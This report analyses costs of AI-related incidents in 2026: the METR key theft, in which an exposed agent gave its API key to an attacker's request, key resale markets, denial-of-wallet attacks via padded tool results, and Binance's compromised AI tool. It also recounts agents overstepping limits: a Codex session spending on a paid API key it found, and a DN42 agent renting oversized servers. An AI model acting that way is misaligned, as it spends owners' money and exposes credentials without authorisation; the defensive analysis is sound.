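A subscription business such as PocketOS loses few sales at first during an outage because its customers keep paying. The main risk is that they cancel. For example, a hypothetical software firm with 200 customers, each paying $300 a month, is down for two days. It credits each customer $20, for a total of $4,000. Four employees each spend 20 hours on repairs at $60 an hour, which costs $4,800. If ten customers leave who would have stayed two more years, at a profit of $200 a month each, the firm loses another $48,000. These departures account for about 85% of the $56,800 total, and they may happen months later, when contracts come up for renewal.

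Missing data also keeps costing money after service resumes. PocketOS had its software back within about 30 hours, but its customers then worked from records three months out of date and wrote down new bookings by hand. When the real data returned on Sunday, someone presumably had to merge it with what customers had entered since Friday. An earlier recovery would have avoided most of that work and the wait.

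Companies may then spend money to prevent a repeat. AllMind's summary of the Business Insider report describes a 90-day programme at Amazon that requires two people to review changes to about 335 of its most important systems. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. Both can be true if the reviews apply to every change, whether or not the engineer used AI. AllMind guesses, without offering measurements, that stricter controls of this kind could slow engineering work by 10% to 25%. Adding a reviewer to every change on those systems costs money, and counts of lost orders do not include that expense.

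## The model access stolen from METR

In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, and used it to run models on METR's account for three weeks. At commercial prices, this use would have cost about $600,000. METR lost no cash because the models' developer had given it the credits for free.

### How the attacker got the key

METR (2026) reported on 31 August that one of its researchers had been running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher managed them through a dashboard deliberately placed on the public internet, behind a Google login. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from the researcher's descriptions. A flaw made it fail open, so when the login check stopped working, it let everyone in. The dashboard stayed open for several days. If it had failed closed, the researcher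 would have been locked out too and would soon have noticed.

METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the researcher's agents for its API key, and the agent supplied it. This was a direct prompt injection, though it may have taken no trickery. Only the login distinguished the researcher from a stranger, so without it the agent could not tell that someone else was asking.

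The attacker also added their own login key to the server so that they could return. Repairing the dashboard alone would therefore not have shut them out. Switching off the server would not have ended their model access either, because the stolen API key worked from any computer until someone cancelled it.

A safer design keeps the key off the server. The agent sends its requests to a separate program, called a gateway, which adds the key and forwards them to the model's provider. Unit 42 recommends gateways, and its parent company sells one. With a gateway, the attacker could still have used the agents through the open dashboard, but could not have stolen the key.

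METR's rules may have made the key seem less dangerous than it was. METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity and puts keys for public models in the second-lowest. It tries to keep researchers' work at the lower levels convenient. This makes sense for protecting secrets, since such a key gives access only to models that anyone can pay to use, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information. But a thief can still use the key to run up large charges.

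### What the $600,000 measures

METR lost one key and the credits were free, so the headline of ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* is misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* more accurately describes the $600,000 as the credits' commercial value rather than a direct financial loss. The model developer bore the cost of running the machines.

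METR did have to pay for the response, including its security consultant, Calif, but gives no figure. It may also have lost some capacity, because providers usually limit how many requests an account can send per minute, and the thief's requests would have counted towards METR's limit. METR doesn't report that this delayed any of its research.

### Why METR took three weeks to notice

Heavy use was normal at METR because its evaluations consume many model tokens. Staff who test unreleased models were also used to strange error messages, including many false reports that they had exceeded a rate limit, so an error that would have alarmed a small company looked routine to them.

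METR's internal usage dashboard also let only some users see rate-limited requests, which a provider rejects because an account has sent too many. A sudden rise in them can mean that a thief is using up the account's capacity, but most of the people who might have recognised the problem may not have been able to see the rise.

The third reason was the lack of a spending limit. METR was not paying for the credits, so no budget would run out and no unexpected bill would arrive. At the time, there was also no way to set a limit on this kind of key. The Stack's *How a vibe coded app let hackers use $600k* puts this point at the top.

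METR eventually recognised that no evaluation explained the large increase in use. It could have noticed this much earlier by matching each key's use to a list of planned work. An alert based on total use would have been less helpful. If legitimate use varies between almost nothing and $50,000 a day, an alert set at $60,000 misses a thief who spends $28,000 on a quiet day, and one set at $20,000 goes off during ordinary evaluations until people ignore it.

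### What METR changed

Once METR had traced the use to the personal server, it revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and replaced every credential on it. It copied the contents of the researcher's laptop for investigators, wiped the laptop and notified the model developer. METR's staff and Calif found no compromise beyond the one key.

METR then tightened its rules on putting company credentials or data on outside machines, and introduced a formal security review for researchers who put applications on the public internet. Either measure could have prevented this theft if the researcher had followed it. METR also made credentials expire sooner, reduced some permissions, expanded its monitoring and worked to remove false alarms.

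METR added spending alerts to keys "where possible" and began monitoring for unusual use of keys. These measures should help it contain misuse sooner, but METR does not say whether keys like the stolen one can now have a hard limit.

An early warning helped METR respond to a second campaign against it in May. Someone told METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated, but a few days later it put one vulnerable service back online without noticing the bug. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited it.

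### An $82,314 bill for a three-person company

A smaller theft could have ruined three developers in Mexico. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that someone obtained their Google Cloud key between 11 and 12 February 2026 and used it mainly to generate text and images with Gemini 3 Pro. The team normally spent about $180 a month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, the thief ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours.

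These figures come from a Reddit post by one of the developers and describe an unpaid bill. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), published on 5 March, says that Google had not reduced the charge by then. The developers feared that paying even a third of it, about $27,400, could bankrupt them.

At $180 a month, the team normally spent about $6 a day. The thief spent about $41,157 a day, nearly 6,900 times as much. The 455-fold increase reported in the press compares two days of theft with a month of ordinary use. No plausible growth in the team's business could explain the thief's spending, so an automatic rule could easily have flagged it. At METR, by contrast, the thief's use could pass for another large evaluation.

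Accounts differ on how the key leaked. Some commenters said the developers had uploaded it to a public code repository, but the developers denied knowingly exposing it. Other Reddit users blamed Google for changing its rules on which keys had to be secret, according to Tom's Hardware. If they are right, the developers could have followed the old rules and still left a usable key in public.

The team's protection options depended on which Google service it used. Tom's Hardware says customers of Google AI Studio could limit the number of requests per day or minute, while those of the main cloud service could set budget alerts. A request quota is a hard limit, although on requests rather than dollars. If a quota had capped usage at ten times the team's normal level, the theft would have cost about $120 over two days.

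Spending caps do not always limit the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes a similar theft, in which an attacker found an old public key and sent 60,000 requests. The bill came to nearly 13 times the account's $1,400 cap. Delayed billing data can cause such an overrun even without a theft.

Google's own systems have stopped at least one theft sooner. A customer's post on Google's developer forum, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, describes a project that had been idle for months. Its billing record showed no use from 25 to 27 April and a single spike on 28 April. Google automatically suspended the project shortly after the spike, but the customer still had a bill of about $6,000. Any use of an idle project was suspicious, and a rule that blocked the first request could have kept the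 loss near zero.

### Bills of nearly a million dollars

Unit 42 has investigated cases in which attackers found exposed credentials and connected them to a resale service within minutes. It says this led to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone discovered and contained the theft. It does not make clear whether a single organisation received the whole bill. It also gives no duration, so we cannot calculate a daily rate.

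Two other companies describe losses of about the same size. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an article for the identity company Okta, mentions an organisation that received a bill of nearly $1 million. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google and its security business Mandiant found a resale service that had passed almost $1 million in model costs to one victim. Neither article names the victim, and both may describe the same theft, so adding the sums could count one loss twice.

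Google's investigators have also seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a day. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes their finding that charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. As with the Mexican team's bill, these are amounts charged, and a provider may later forgive some of them.

### Resale and the speed of the losses

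A thief using a stolen key for a personal project would struggle to spend $40,000 a day, but a reseller can send requests from thousands of customers through the same key at once. Such resellers, which Unit 42 calls "transfer stations", collect access to many accounts, some of it stolen, and sell it at a discount. Their software can switch to another account when one stops working, and Unit 42 says they can generate tens of millions of requests a day.

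One service in Google's investigation offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, according to Sugue. If 1,000 customers paid that price and each used $10 worth of models a day, the reseller would take in $60,000 a month, while the owners of the stolen keys would face $300,000 in charges. The reseller can profit from selling access at a fifth of its list price because the key owners are billed for the models. Customers with an unlimited plan also have little reason to limit their use.

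Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a supply chain in which criminals find exposed AI services, check that they work and sell access to them. Checking can be almost immediate. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports on decoy servers that held fake Amazon credentials. In one theft, someone tried the credentials on Amazon's cheapest text-generating model within ten seconds of taking them. Nobody lost money through the decoys, but with a real key, the thief would have confirmed that it worked before its owner could react to an alert.

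Spending may start long after a key is stolen. Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, describes an experiment in which researchers at Stony Brook University left working keys in 300 decoy software packages. A bot tested one of the Amazon keys after 7.86 seconds. The OpenAI keys sat unused for weeks, and then someone spent the balance in under 24 hours. The researchers suspect that the keys were checked and resold before a buyer used them. Every drained AI key had unrestricted permissions.

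The Stony Brook keys and Unit 42's cases, in which resale took place within minutes, suggest that the delay before a thief starts spending on an exposed key varies widely. An owner who replaces the key before the spending starts loses nothing, but may have only a few minutes to do so.

### Loss as rate multiplied by time

If a thief spends at a steady rate, the gross loss is that rate multiplied by the time to containment. METR's $600,000 over 21 days averages about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. The Gemini bill of $82,314 over 48 hours averages about $1,715 an hour. The Gemini thief spent about 44% faster, but METR's thief had access for more than ten times as long. The table shows the gross loss at each average rate for shorter and longer times to containment.

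| Theft | One hour | One day | One week | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, value of free credits | $1,190 | $28,600 | $200,000 | About $600,000 in three weeks |
| Gemini key in Mexico, amount billed | $1,715 | $41,157 | $288,100 | $82,314 in about 48 hours |

If METR had contained the theft in 48 hours, the stolen credits would have been worth about $57,000. If the Mexican team had taken three weeks to contain its theft, its bill would have reached about $864,000, provided Google had let the use continue. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from time to containment. However, an hour of theft cost the two victims very different amounts relative to their means. For the Mexican team, it cost more than nine months of normal use.

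Real use is seldom steady. A thief may test a key with a few cheap requests, wait for a buyer and then pass it to many customers at once. Demand also changes during the day, and the provider's rate limits can hold it down. For uneven use, the loss is the sum of what the thief spends in each period:

gross loss = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ

where r₁ is the spending on the first day, r₂ on the second, and so on until containment on day t.

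METR has not published daily figures, and very different patterns of use could produce the same total. If the thief used $2,000 worth of credits a day for two weeks and about $81,700 a day in the third, containment after one week would have limited the loss to $14,000. If the thief instead used $70,000 a day in the first week and about $7,900 a day after that, the loss after one week would already have been $490,000. At a steady rate, it would have been $200,000.

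Bursts can be much shorter than a day. In a case from May, according to the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or over 1,600 a second (Business Standard, 2026). In one of Google's cases, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. The cost can't be calculated from these counts, because a request can be a few words or a long document. Cancelling the key an hour after a two-minute burst would not have prevented any of it.

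### Limits that a thief cannot raise

A small company can set a hard limit far below what a thief would spend and still leave plenty of room for its own work, but METR would have found this harder. If its evaluations sometimes need $50,000 a day, a limit at that level would not have stopped a thief who averaged $28,600 on days when METR used little.

Separate keys would solve much of this problem. Heaton recommends giving each application its own key, with only the access it needs. If the researcher's personal project had used a key limited to $500 a day, three weeks of theft would have consumed at most $10,500 in credits. METR's provider could not limit the key at the time, but a gateway run by METR could have counted the requests and refused any above the limit. A gateway needs strong protection, since it may hold keys for several providers. Heaton reports that attackers have been looking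 for gateways for this reason.

The limit must also be one that the thief cannot change. Unit 42 warns that attackers who take over a privileged developer account can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. Cancelling one key would not have stopped this attacker, who could create another account. The owner would have had to revoke the access that let the attacker create accounts.

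## Agents that ran up their own cloud bills

An agent can run up a large bill for model usage through its own work, without any theft. Alerts meant to catch unusual spending may come too late or not at all.

In May 2026 an AWS customer got an unexpected bill of about $30,000 for using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models from several developers. The customer had received no warning. The newsletter Last Week in AWS doesn't say what was using the model, so the cause could have been an agent, an ordinary program or a stolen key.

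AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection tool alerts customers to unusual spending, but it did not monitor AWS Marketplace, the shop for other companies' products through which AWS billed Claude on Bedrock. The customer also had free credits from Activate, AWS's programme for start-ups, which covered the charges for weeks, so no invoice revealed them. METR's free credits had helped to hide the theft of its key in the same way.

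The newsletter calls this exclusion silent, but a version of AWS's user guide from before August lists Claude on Bedrock among the charges the tool doesn't cover. It recommends AWS Budgets, which compares total spending with an amount the customer sets. It is unclear whether the guide already included this note in May. Even if it did, a customer could reasonably have expected the tool to cover Bedrock, since AWS provides both.

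On 19 August, AWS (2026) announced that Cost Anomaly Detection now covers Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock, with no setup required. Neither the announcement nor the newsletter mentions a refund for the May customer, so the $30,000 is the amount billed and the net loss is unknown. The tool may still miss a new user's mistake because, according to the guide, it needs ten days of past use before it can detect anything unusual in a newly adopted service.

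Amazon took five months to notice a much larger overrun on one of its own projects. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, citing the Financial Times, describes an internal project that used Claude to match author records with products in Amazon's store. The project ran 860% over budget and failed. If the $1.8 million is the total cost, the budget was about $188,000.

### Oversized servers for a hobby network

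The clearest case of an agent running up its own cloud bill involves DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet technology. On 9 May 2026 an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. Lan Tian (2026) quotes the request in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent said its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire. DN42's members told it to read the registration guide.

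The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The agent planned a system of five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It then repeatedly reapplied the template for this system, which created duplicates. About a day later, the operator noticed that AWS had charged their card $6,531.30.

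DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. AWS later reduced the bill from $6,531.30 to $1,894, which cut the operator's loss by 71%.

InfoQ relies on Lan Tian's account, so the evidence for this case comes from one DN42 participant who saw the operator's side from outside. Other people may also have added to the bill, because Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's AWS traffic and on trying "tarpits" (traps that keep an automated program busy) against it.

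The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed." A better agent might well have chosen a smaller server, but the operator's credential would still have let it rent the large ones.

### A Codex session that switched to a paid service

In July 2026, a coding agent kept working at its user's expense after its subscription allowance ran out, according to the user's account in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026). The user describes giving ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a large batch of images and videos to analyse. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription with a usage limit, and each had instructions to keep working until its share was complete.

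One session wrote scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's API, which charges by the token. The key they used was already in the same folder, in a settings file for dev112's own application. On 19 July the scripts made 1,917 requests, which cost about $453 in total, or 24 cents each. The scripts could also use Google's Gemini through another key in the file. Google charged for some Gemini use, but dev112 cannot separate any use by the scripts from the application's normal traffic.

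The instructions forbade Codex to use the ChatGPT website but did not mention the API, which dev112 had never planned to use. In dev112's experience, another agent, Claude Code, always asked before spending money, and they assumed Codex would too.

dev112 had also set a monthly spending limit of $600, alerts at 80% and 100% of it, and a $600 cap on automatic card payments, but July's bill still came to $812.47. The user concluded that the limit had worked only as a notification. A hard limit would have saved $212, though it might also have shut down the application, which used the same key. OpenAI closed the first support case without a refund, citing its terms of use.

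This is a single user's account, although dev112 supports it with billing records and excerpts from the agent's transcript. The order of events is somewhat unclear from the excerpts. According to the line numbers in the post, the scripts appear near the beginning of the saved transcript, and the message about the subscription limit appears at the very end. Unless the file is out of order, the agent started using the paid API before its allowance ran out, which would mean it wasn't getting around a limit, though the charges would be the same. A forum participant suggested that Codex should ask for approval when it moves from a subscription to paid use. If the agent did use the paid API early, that requirement would have to apply from the start of a task, not only when the allowance runs out.

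The approval would also have to cover scripts because, as dev112 points out, a separate program that can read a key can spend money without triggering any prompt in Codex.

### How small charges add up

After a failure, an agent told to finish a task tends to try again, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message. The agent's owner pays for each attempt. A rule to stop after a few failures helps only with the step it covers. The Codex scripts allowed three attempts by default and still sent nearly two thousand requests, because nothing limited the total number of requests.

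Agents can also start other agents or programs. If one agent starts three more, and each of those starts three, 13 are running. After another round, there are 40. A limit on the original agent may not apply to the rest, just as the subscription limit applied to the Codex session but not to its scripts.

A rented server costs money until someone switches it off, even when the agent that started it has nothing to do. Stopping the agent does not necessarily stop the charges, so an owner who shuts one down in a hurry also needs a list of everything it rented.

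Repeated text is a less obvious cost. The whole conversation goes to the model again after every tool call, and the provider charges for all of it each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input:

total input = N × P + ½ × N × (N − 1) × T

N is the number of calls to the model, P is the length of the starting text and T is the average length of a tool result. The model receives the first result N − 1 times, the second N − 2 times, and so on, so the total grows roughly with the square of N.

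Suppose the bicycle wholesaler asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier of a brake cable. The agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each web page it reads adds 2,000. At $8 per million input tokens, the costs are as follows.

| Calls to the model | Input for the last call, in tokens | Total input, in tokens | Total input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | $1.12 |
| 20 | 43,000 | 480,000 | $3.84 |
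| 50 | 103,000 | 2,700,000 | $21.60 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10,400,000 | $83.20 |

The agent costs about 74 times as much to run when it makes ten times as many calls. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the cost, but it still grows faster than the number of calls. An owner who has seen the agent make ten calls for about a dollar could therefore badly underestimate the cost of leaving it to run overnight.

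Repeated text probably accounts for little of the Codex bill, which was high mainly because the scripts made so many requests. Those requests averaged about 32,000 tokens.

### Why the bill comes after the damage

According to InfoQ, a request to start a server appears within minutes in CloudTrail, AWS's log of actions in an account, but the server's cost may take a day to appear in billing data. Billing takes longer because AWS must measure the use, apply a price and subtract any discounts, while the log only has to record who requested what.

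Tools that rely on billing data have the same delay. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection runs about three times a day on processed data, and AWS warns that it can take up to 24 hours to detect a problem. AWS Budgets can restrict an account automatically if the customer sets it up to, but it also uses delayed figures, so the money may already be spent by then. InfoQ describes a stolen-key case in which a three-person agency incurred a $14,000 charge in a single day.

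An alert whenever someone started a 48-processor server would have suited the DN42 case. Few hobbyists rent servers that large, so the alerts would have caused little nuisance. If the charges built up evenly over 24 hours, the operator would have owed about $68 after the first 15 minutes.

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted in InfoQ, recommends such alerts together with a policy that prevents an agent's account from starting expensive types of server. The policy would have blocked the DN42 agent's plan even if the operator had been asleep. It should also limit the number of servers, because an agent could otherwise rent a hundred small servers instead of five large ones.

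InfoQ also recommends alerts on model calls, but a company whose software calls Claude thousands of times a day would learn little from an alert for each one. It would need to count calls or model tokens for each key and compare the count with that key's normal use.

The log must also be kept somewhere that records requests from every program, such as at the service that receives them. dev112 looked in Codex's own log and found no calls to the paid API, because the scripts had made them as separate programs. OpenAI could have logged the requests at its end, but dev112 had not turned on that logging, which does not work retroactively. dev112 discovered the charges on the billing dashboard.

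### Denial-of-wallet attacks

An attacker can cause runaway costs deliberately. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker tries to make a victim's system do unnecessary work that the victim has to pay for. The term comes from serverless computing, in which customers pay each time a program runs. Zhang and colleagues applied the term to agents in a paper published in September 2026.

In one study, the attacker controls the results of an outside service that the agent already uses, such as a document search. The attacker lacks the victim's credentials and cannot change the user's request. But the agent keeps the service's results in its context, so unnecessary text in one result can add to the cost of every later call. A list of approved tools does not prevent this, because the service is on the list.

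The researchers could calculate a list price for 69 attacked sessions and nine normal ones. The attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while the normal sessions averaged 1.4 cents and never exceeded 2.5 cents. The paper also reports a 14,293-fold increase, but this compares a session's total input with the input for its first call, not the cost of a session with and without the attack.

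Even the difference between 82 cents and 1.4 cents overstates the effect of the added text alone, because the normal sessions involved a different task and could end sooner. When the researchers compared sessions of four turns each, two types of attack raised the cost by 19% to 31%. A third barely changed it with one provider and lowered it by 12% with another. Most of the extra cost therefore seems to come from keeping the agent working longer, as expected from the formula.

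The main experiments used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and newer ones may abandon a pointless search sooner. But providers bill for repeated text in the same way even when the model is better. In a small check with GPT-5.5, the researchers added about 400 tokens to each result. In one session, the agent completed its task normally, but the extra input grew from 404 tokens at the second call to 812 at the third and 1,214 at the fourth.

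Zhang and colleagues report only experimental results and do not estimate how often anyone attempts such an attack. The attacker earns nothing directly, unlike a thief who resells access to a model, so the likely motive would be sabotage. An affected session costs the victim only 82 cents on average, but 10,000 of them would cost $8,200.

Deleting old results would reduce the cost, but the agent may need them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with each provider when the software deleted those results. When it replaced them with short summaries, they succeeded in 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. On other tasks, keeping the full text cost 21% to 30% more than keeping summaries.

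The researchers combined summaries with four limits in the software that runs the agent. These restrict the total amount of text, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay, although a recording cannot adapt as a real attacker might. They also stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

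Setting the limits was harder. An early limit on tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that required 8 to 12 steps. Making that limit depend on how quickly the text was growing solved the problem, but a 10-cent cost limit still stopped seven of the tasks. In a separate test of 24 tasks, the same cost limit stopped nine, each after the agent had completed nine of ten steps, so the user would have paid for almost all the work and received no result.

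The agent completed 22 tasks, up from 13, when its spending limit could rise to 16 cents as software confirmed its progress. The researchers did not test a fixed 16-cent limit, so the larger budget alone may explain the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 17 had at least one of the four kinds of limit, and only one project had a limit on cost. These figures are weak evidence of how many agents lack a spending limit, because that limit belongs mainly in the software that runs the agent. The maintainers of the protocol's Python library made the same point when they closed the researchers' report.

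## The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole crypto tokens worth about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Binance said in its first detailed report, published on 3 November, that the hackers had misused one of its internal AI tools during the attack. The sum is more than 10,000 times the value of the model access stolen from METR, so any total of losses caused by AI depends almost entirely on whether it includes this theft.

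### From a search advertisement to the wallets

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool that the attackers had promoted through a search advertisement. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the engineer was trying to set up an AI coding assistant at the time. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), the attackers had already learned about the engineer's work and colleagues.

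In September they posed as a fictitious company and approached another engineer through a genuine recruitment platform. After a video call with the company's supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's report at length. On 20 October the attackers used the AI tool, which they reached through the infected work computer, to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers, including the engineer from June. That engineer's machine held a credential for deploying software on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attackers used a credential from the other engineer's computer to reach the service that signs wallet transactions. The transfers began at 20:05 UTC.

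The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a hacking group backed by the North Korean state, for the theft, but North Korea denies any role (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). Binance's findings are still preliminary, and it has hired a security company to review them.

### What Binance has disclosed about the tool

Binance has said very little about what the tool could do. Its report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but news accounts of the report give neither the tool's name nor its normal purpose. 凤凰网's *币安63亿美元被盗案内幕* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters' coverage, notes that the full technical mechanism is also missing. Binance is withholding some technical details so that nobody can use them to plan new attacks, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*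 (2026).

None of these accounts mentions prompt injection, and the passages they quote from Binance's report do not describe it. "Compromised" could mean that the attackers misused the infected engineer's access to the tool, altered its software in a conventional breach, or used prompt injection. It is also unclear whether a language model chose any of the actions that gave the attackers control of the two machines.

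The tool's permissions were probably part of the problem. If the tool had acted only with its user's permissions, an attacker who controlled one engineer's computer should not have been able to take control of two others, unless that engineer already had such access. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) cites guidance that CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued two weeks before the theft. CERT-In recommends giving AI agents limited privileges and separate identities, and logging their consequential actions. Someone reviewing such a log at Binance might have noticed the takeover of the two computers up to nine days before any money left.

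Makhana Mornings also states that the report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said the attackers had used "AI techniques" (quoted in Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026)). He may have meant only the misuse of the internal tool. He could also have meant AI that the attackers used themselves, for example to prepare the interviews, but Binance has published no evidence of that.

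### Why the transfers continued for almost four hours

In the first four minutes, the attackers took 233 million XRP, a crypto token, from five hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet). Greig puts the first batch of transfers, in several currencies, at almost $400 million. An internal alert about these transfers prompted Binance to investigate, but the attackers then took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin.

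Binance suspended withdrawals, yet the last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report. The suspension closed only the exchange's ordinary withdrawal system. Radar Digital explains that the attackers had used the signing service to create authorisations that let them move assets outside that system. Binance had to revoke these authorisations separately and had no procedure for doing so, so its staff had to develop one during the attack.

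The design of the wallets made this harder. Binance had distributed the power to sign transactions, so it had no single private key that could cancel the authorisations immediately. This design protects a wallet against the theft of one key. Binance said in its 30 October statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence of a leaked key. The attackers didn't need one, because they could submit transactions to the signing service.

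Binance finished revoking one wallet's authorisation at 00:10 UTC, about four hours after the first transfer. Between the first and last transfers, an average of about $27 million left every minute. If a hard limit had stopped all transfers after the first batch, the gross loss would have been about $400 million, or 6% of the eventual total.

The security firm Blockaid says its system raised an alert within two minutes of assets leaving, according to FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of the firm's account. As an outside firm, Blockaid could not revoke Binance's authorisations and could only help others limit the damage. Tether and Circle, which issue dollar-pegged crypto tokens and can freeze them, froze part of the stolen holdings within two hours.

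### Frozen, returned and replaced assets

The $6.34 billion is Binance's estimate of the stolen assets' market value. It may change as the company reconciles its records and as prices move, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto payments, put the figure at $6.36 billion.

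Reports of a "recovery" have referred to different things:

| Status of the assets | Latest figure | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or intercepted | About $2.85 billion on 3 November | The attackers cannot move the assets, but Binance does not necessarily have them back |
| Returned to Binance | No confirmed figure on 22 November | Binance has the stolen assets again |
| Replaced in customer balances | 98% by 31 October, and since then all, according to Binance | Binance has bought equivalent assets with its own money |

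Binance fully compensated customers through the purchases in the last row, not by returning stolen assets. Binance (2026) said on 31 October that it was funding the purchases from its corporate treasury, its emergency fund (SAFU) and part of its Futures Insurance Fund. Both funds belong to Binance, so drawing on them does not reduce its loss as a payment from an outside insurer would.

The frozen assets are about 45% of the total, and the rest will be harder to get back. According to Greig, the analysis firm Elliptic found that the thieves had made about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets by early November. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), an update of 22 November, reports that $149 million in bitcoin had gone into coinjoins, which combine several people's payments to hide where the money goes. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. Binance had not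 confirmed how much it had got back.

Five days later, Cabral (2026) published *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*. "Recovery" here means restoring service and the assets behind customers' balances. Customers had been able to make some withdrawals since 1 November, after a pause of almost two days, so some restrictions presumably lasted for most of the month. On 3 December, *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reported that Binance had reimbursed its users but that the emergency fund held only about $500 million.

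Customers who were repaid in full have no net loss on their balances, though some may have lost money because they could not sell or move their holdings during the freeze. Binance's net loss is $6.34 billion if it recovers nothing, or about $3.5 billion if it recovers all the frozen assets and nothing else, not counting the costs of the investigation and of losing any customers.

### How much the AI tool contributed

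The attack depended on the AI tool only for the move from one engineer's computer to the other two. The fake interview put malware on a work computer without the tool. Anyone in control of the wallet engineer's machine could have found the deployment credential there and used it to reach the signing service.

The size of the loss depended on how much the hot wallets held, what the signing service would approve and how long Binance took to revoke the authorisations. The tool had little to do with it, since attackers who had reached the same two computers through another fake interview could have stolen just as much.

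The outside experts quoted in the coverage stress conventional security failures. Tyler Reguly of security company Fortra told Muncaster that organisations need to control what employees can download and run on work laptops, and what permissions they have. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work. Michael Barnhart of security firm DTEX told Reuters that experts had warned about fake job interviews for years. *The Binance breach came through a laptop, not a smart contract* (Chowdhary, 2026) blamed laptop security before Binance disclosed the tool's role, and the disclosure adds a second weakness to that one.

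Journalists have given the tool a larger role in the theft than Binance has. Constantin writes that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but Binance says it got them only as far as two developers' computers. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, goes further. It is probably based on the coding assistant that the engineer was trying to install in June. But the tampered program was a different one, and the malware would have been just as harmful to an engineer who wrote all their code by hand.

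There is still good reason to take the tool seriously, because it turned access to one computer into access to three, including the one with the deployment credential. AsiaOne quotes a person familiar with the theft as saying that only a limited number of engineers have direct access to the wallets. The attackers had few people to target, so it mattered that the tool let them reach two of them without another deception.

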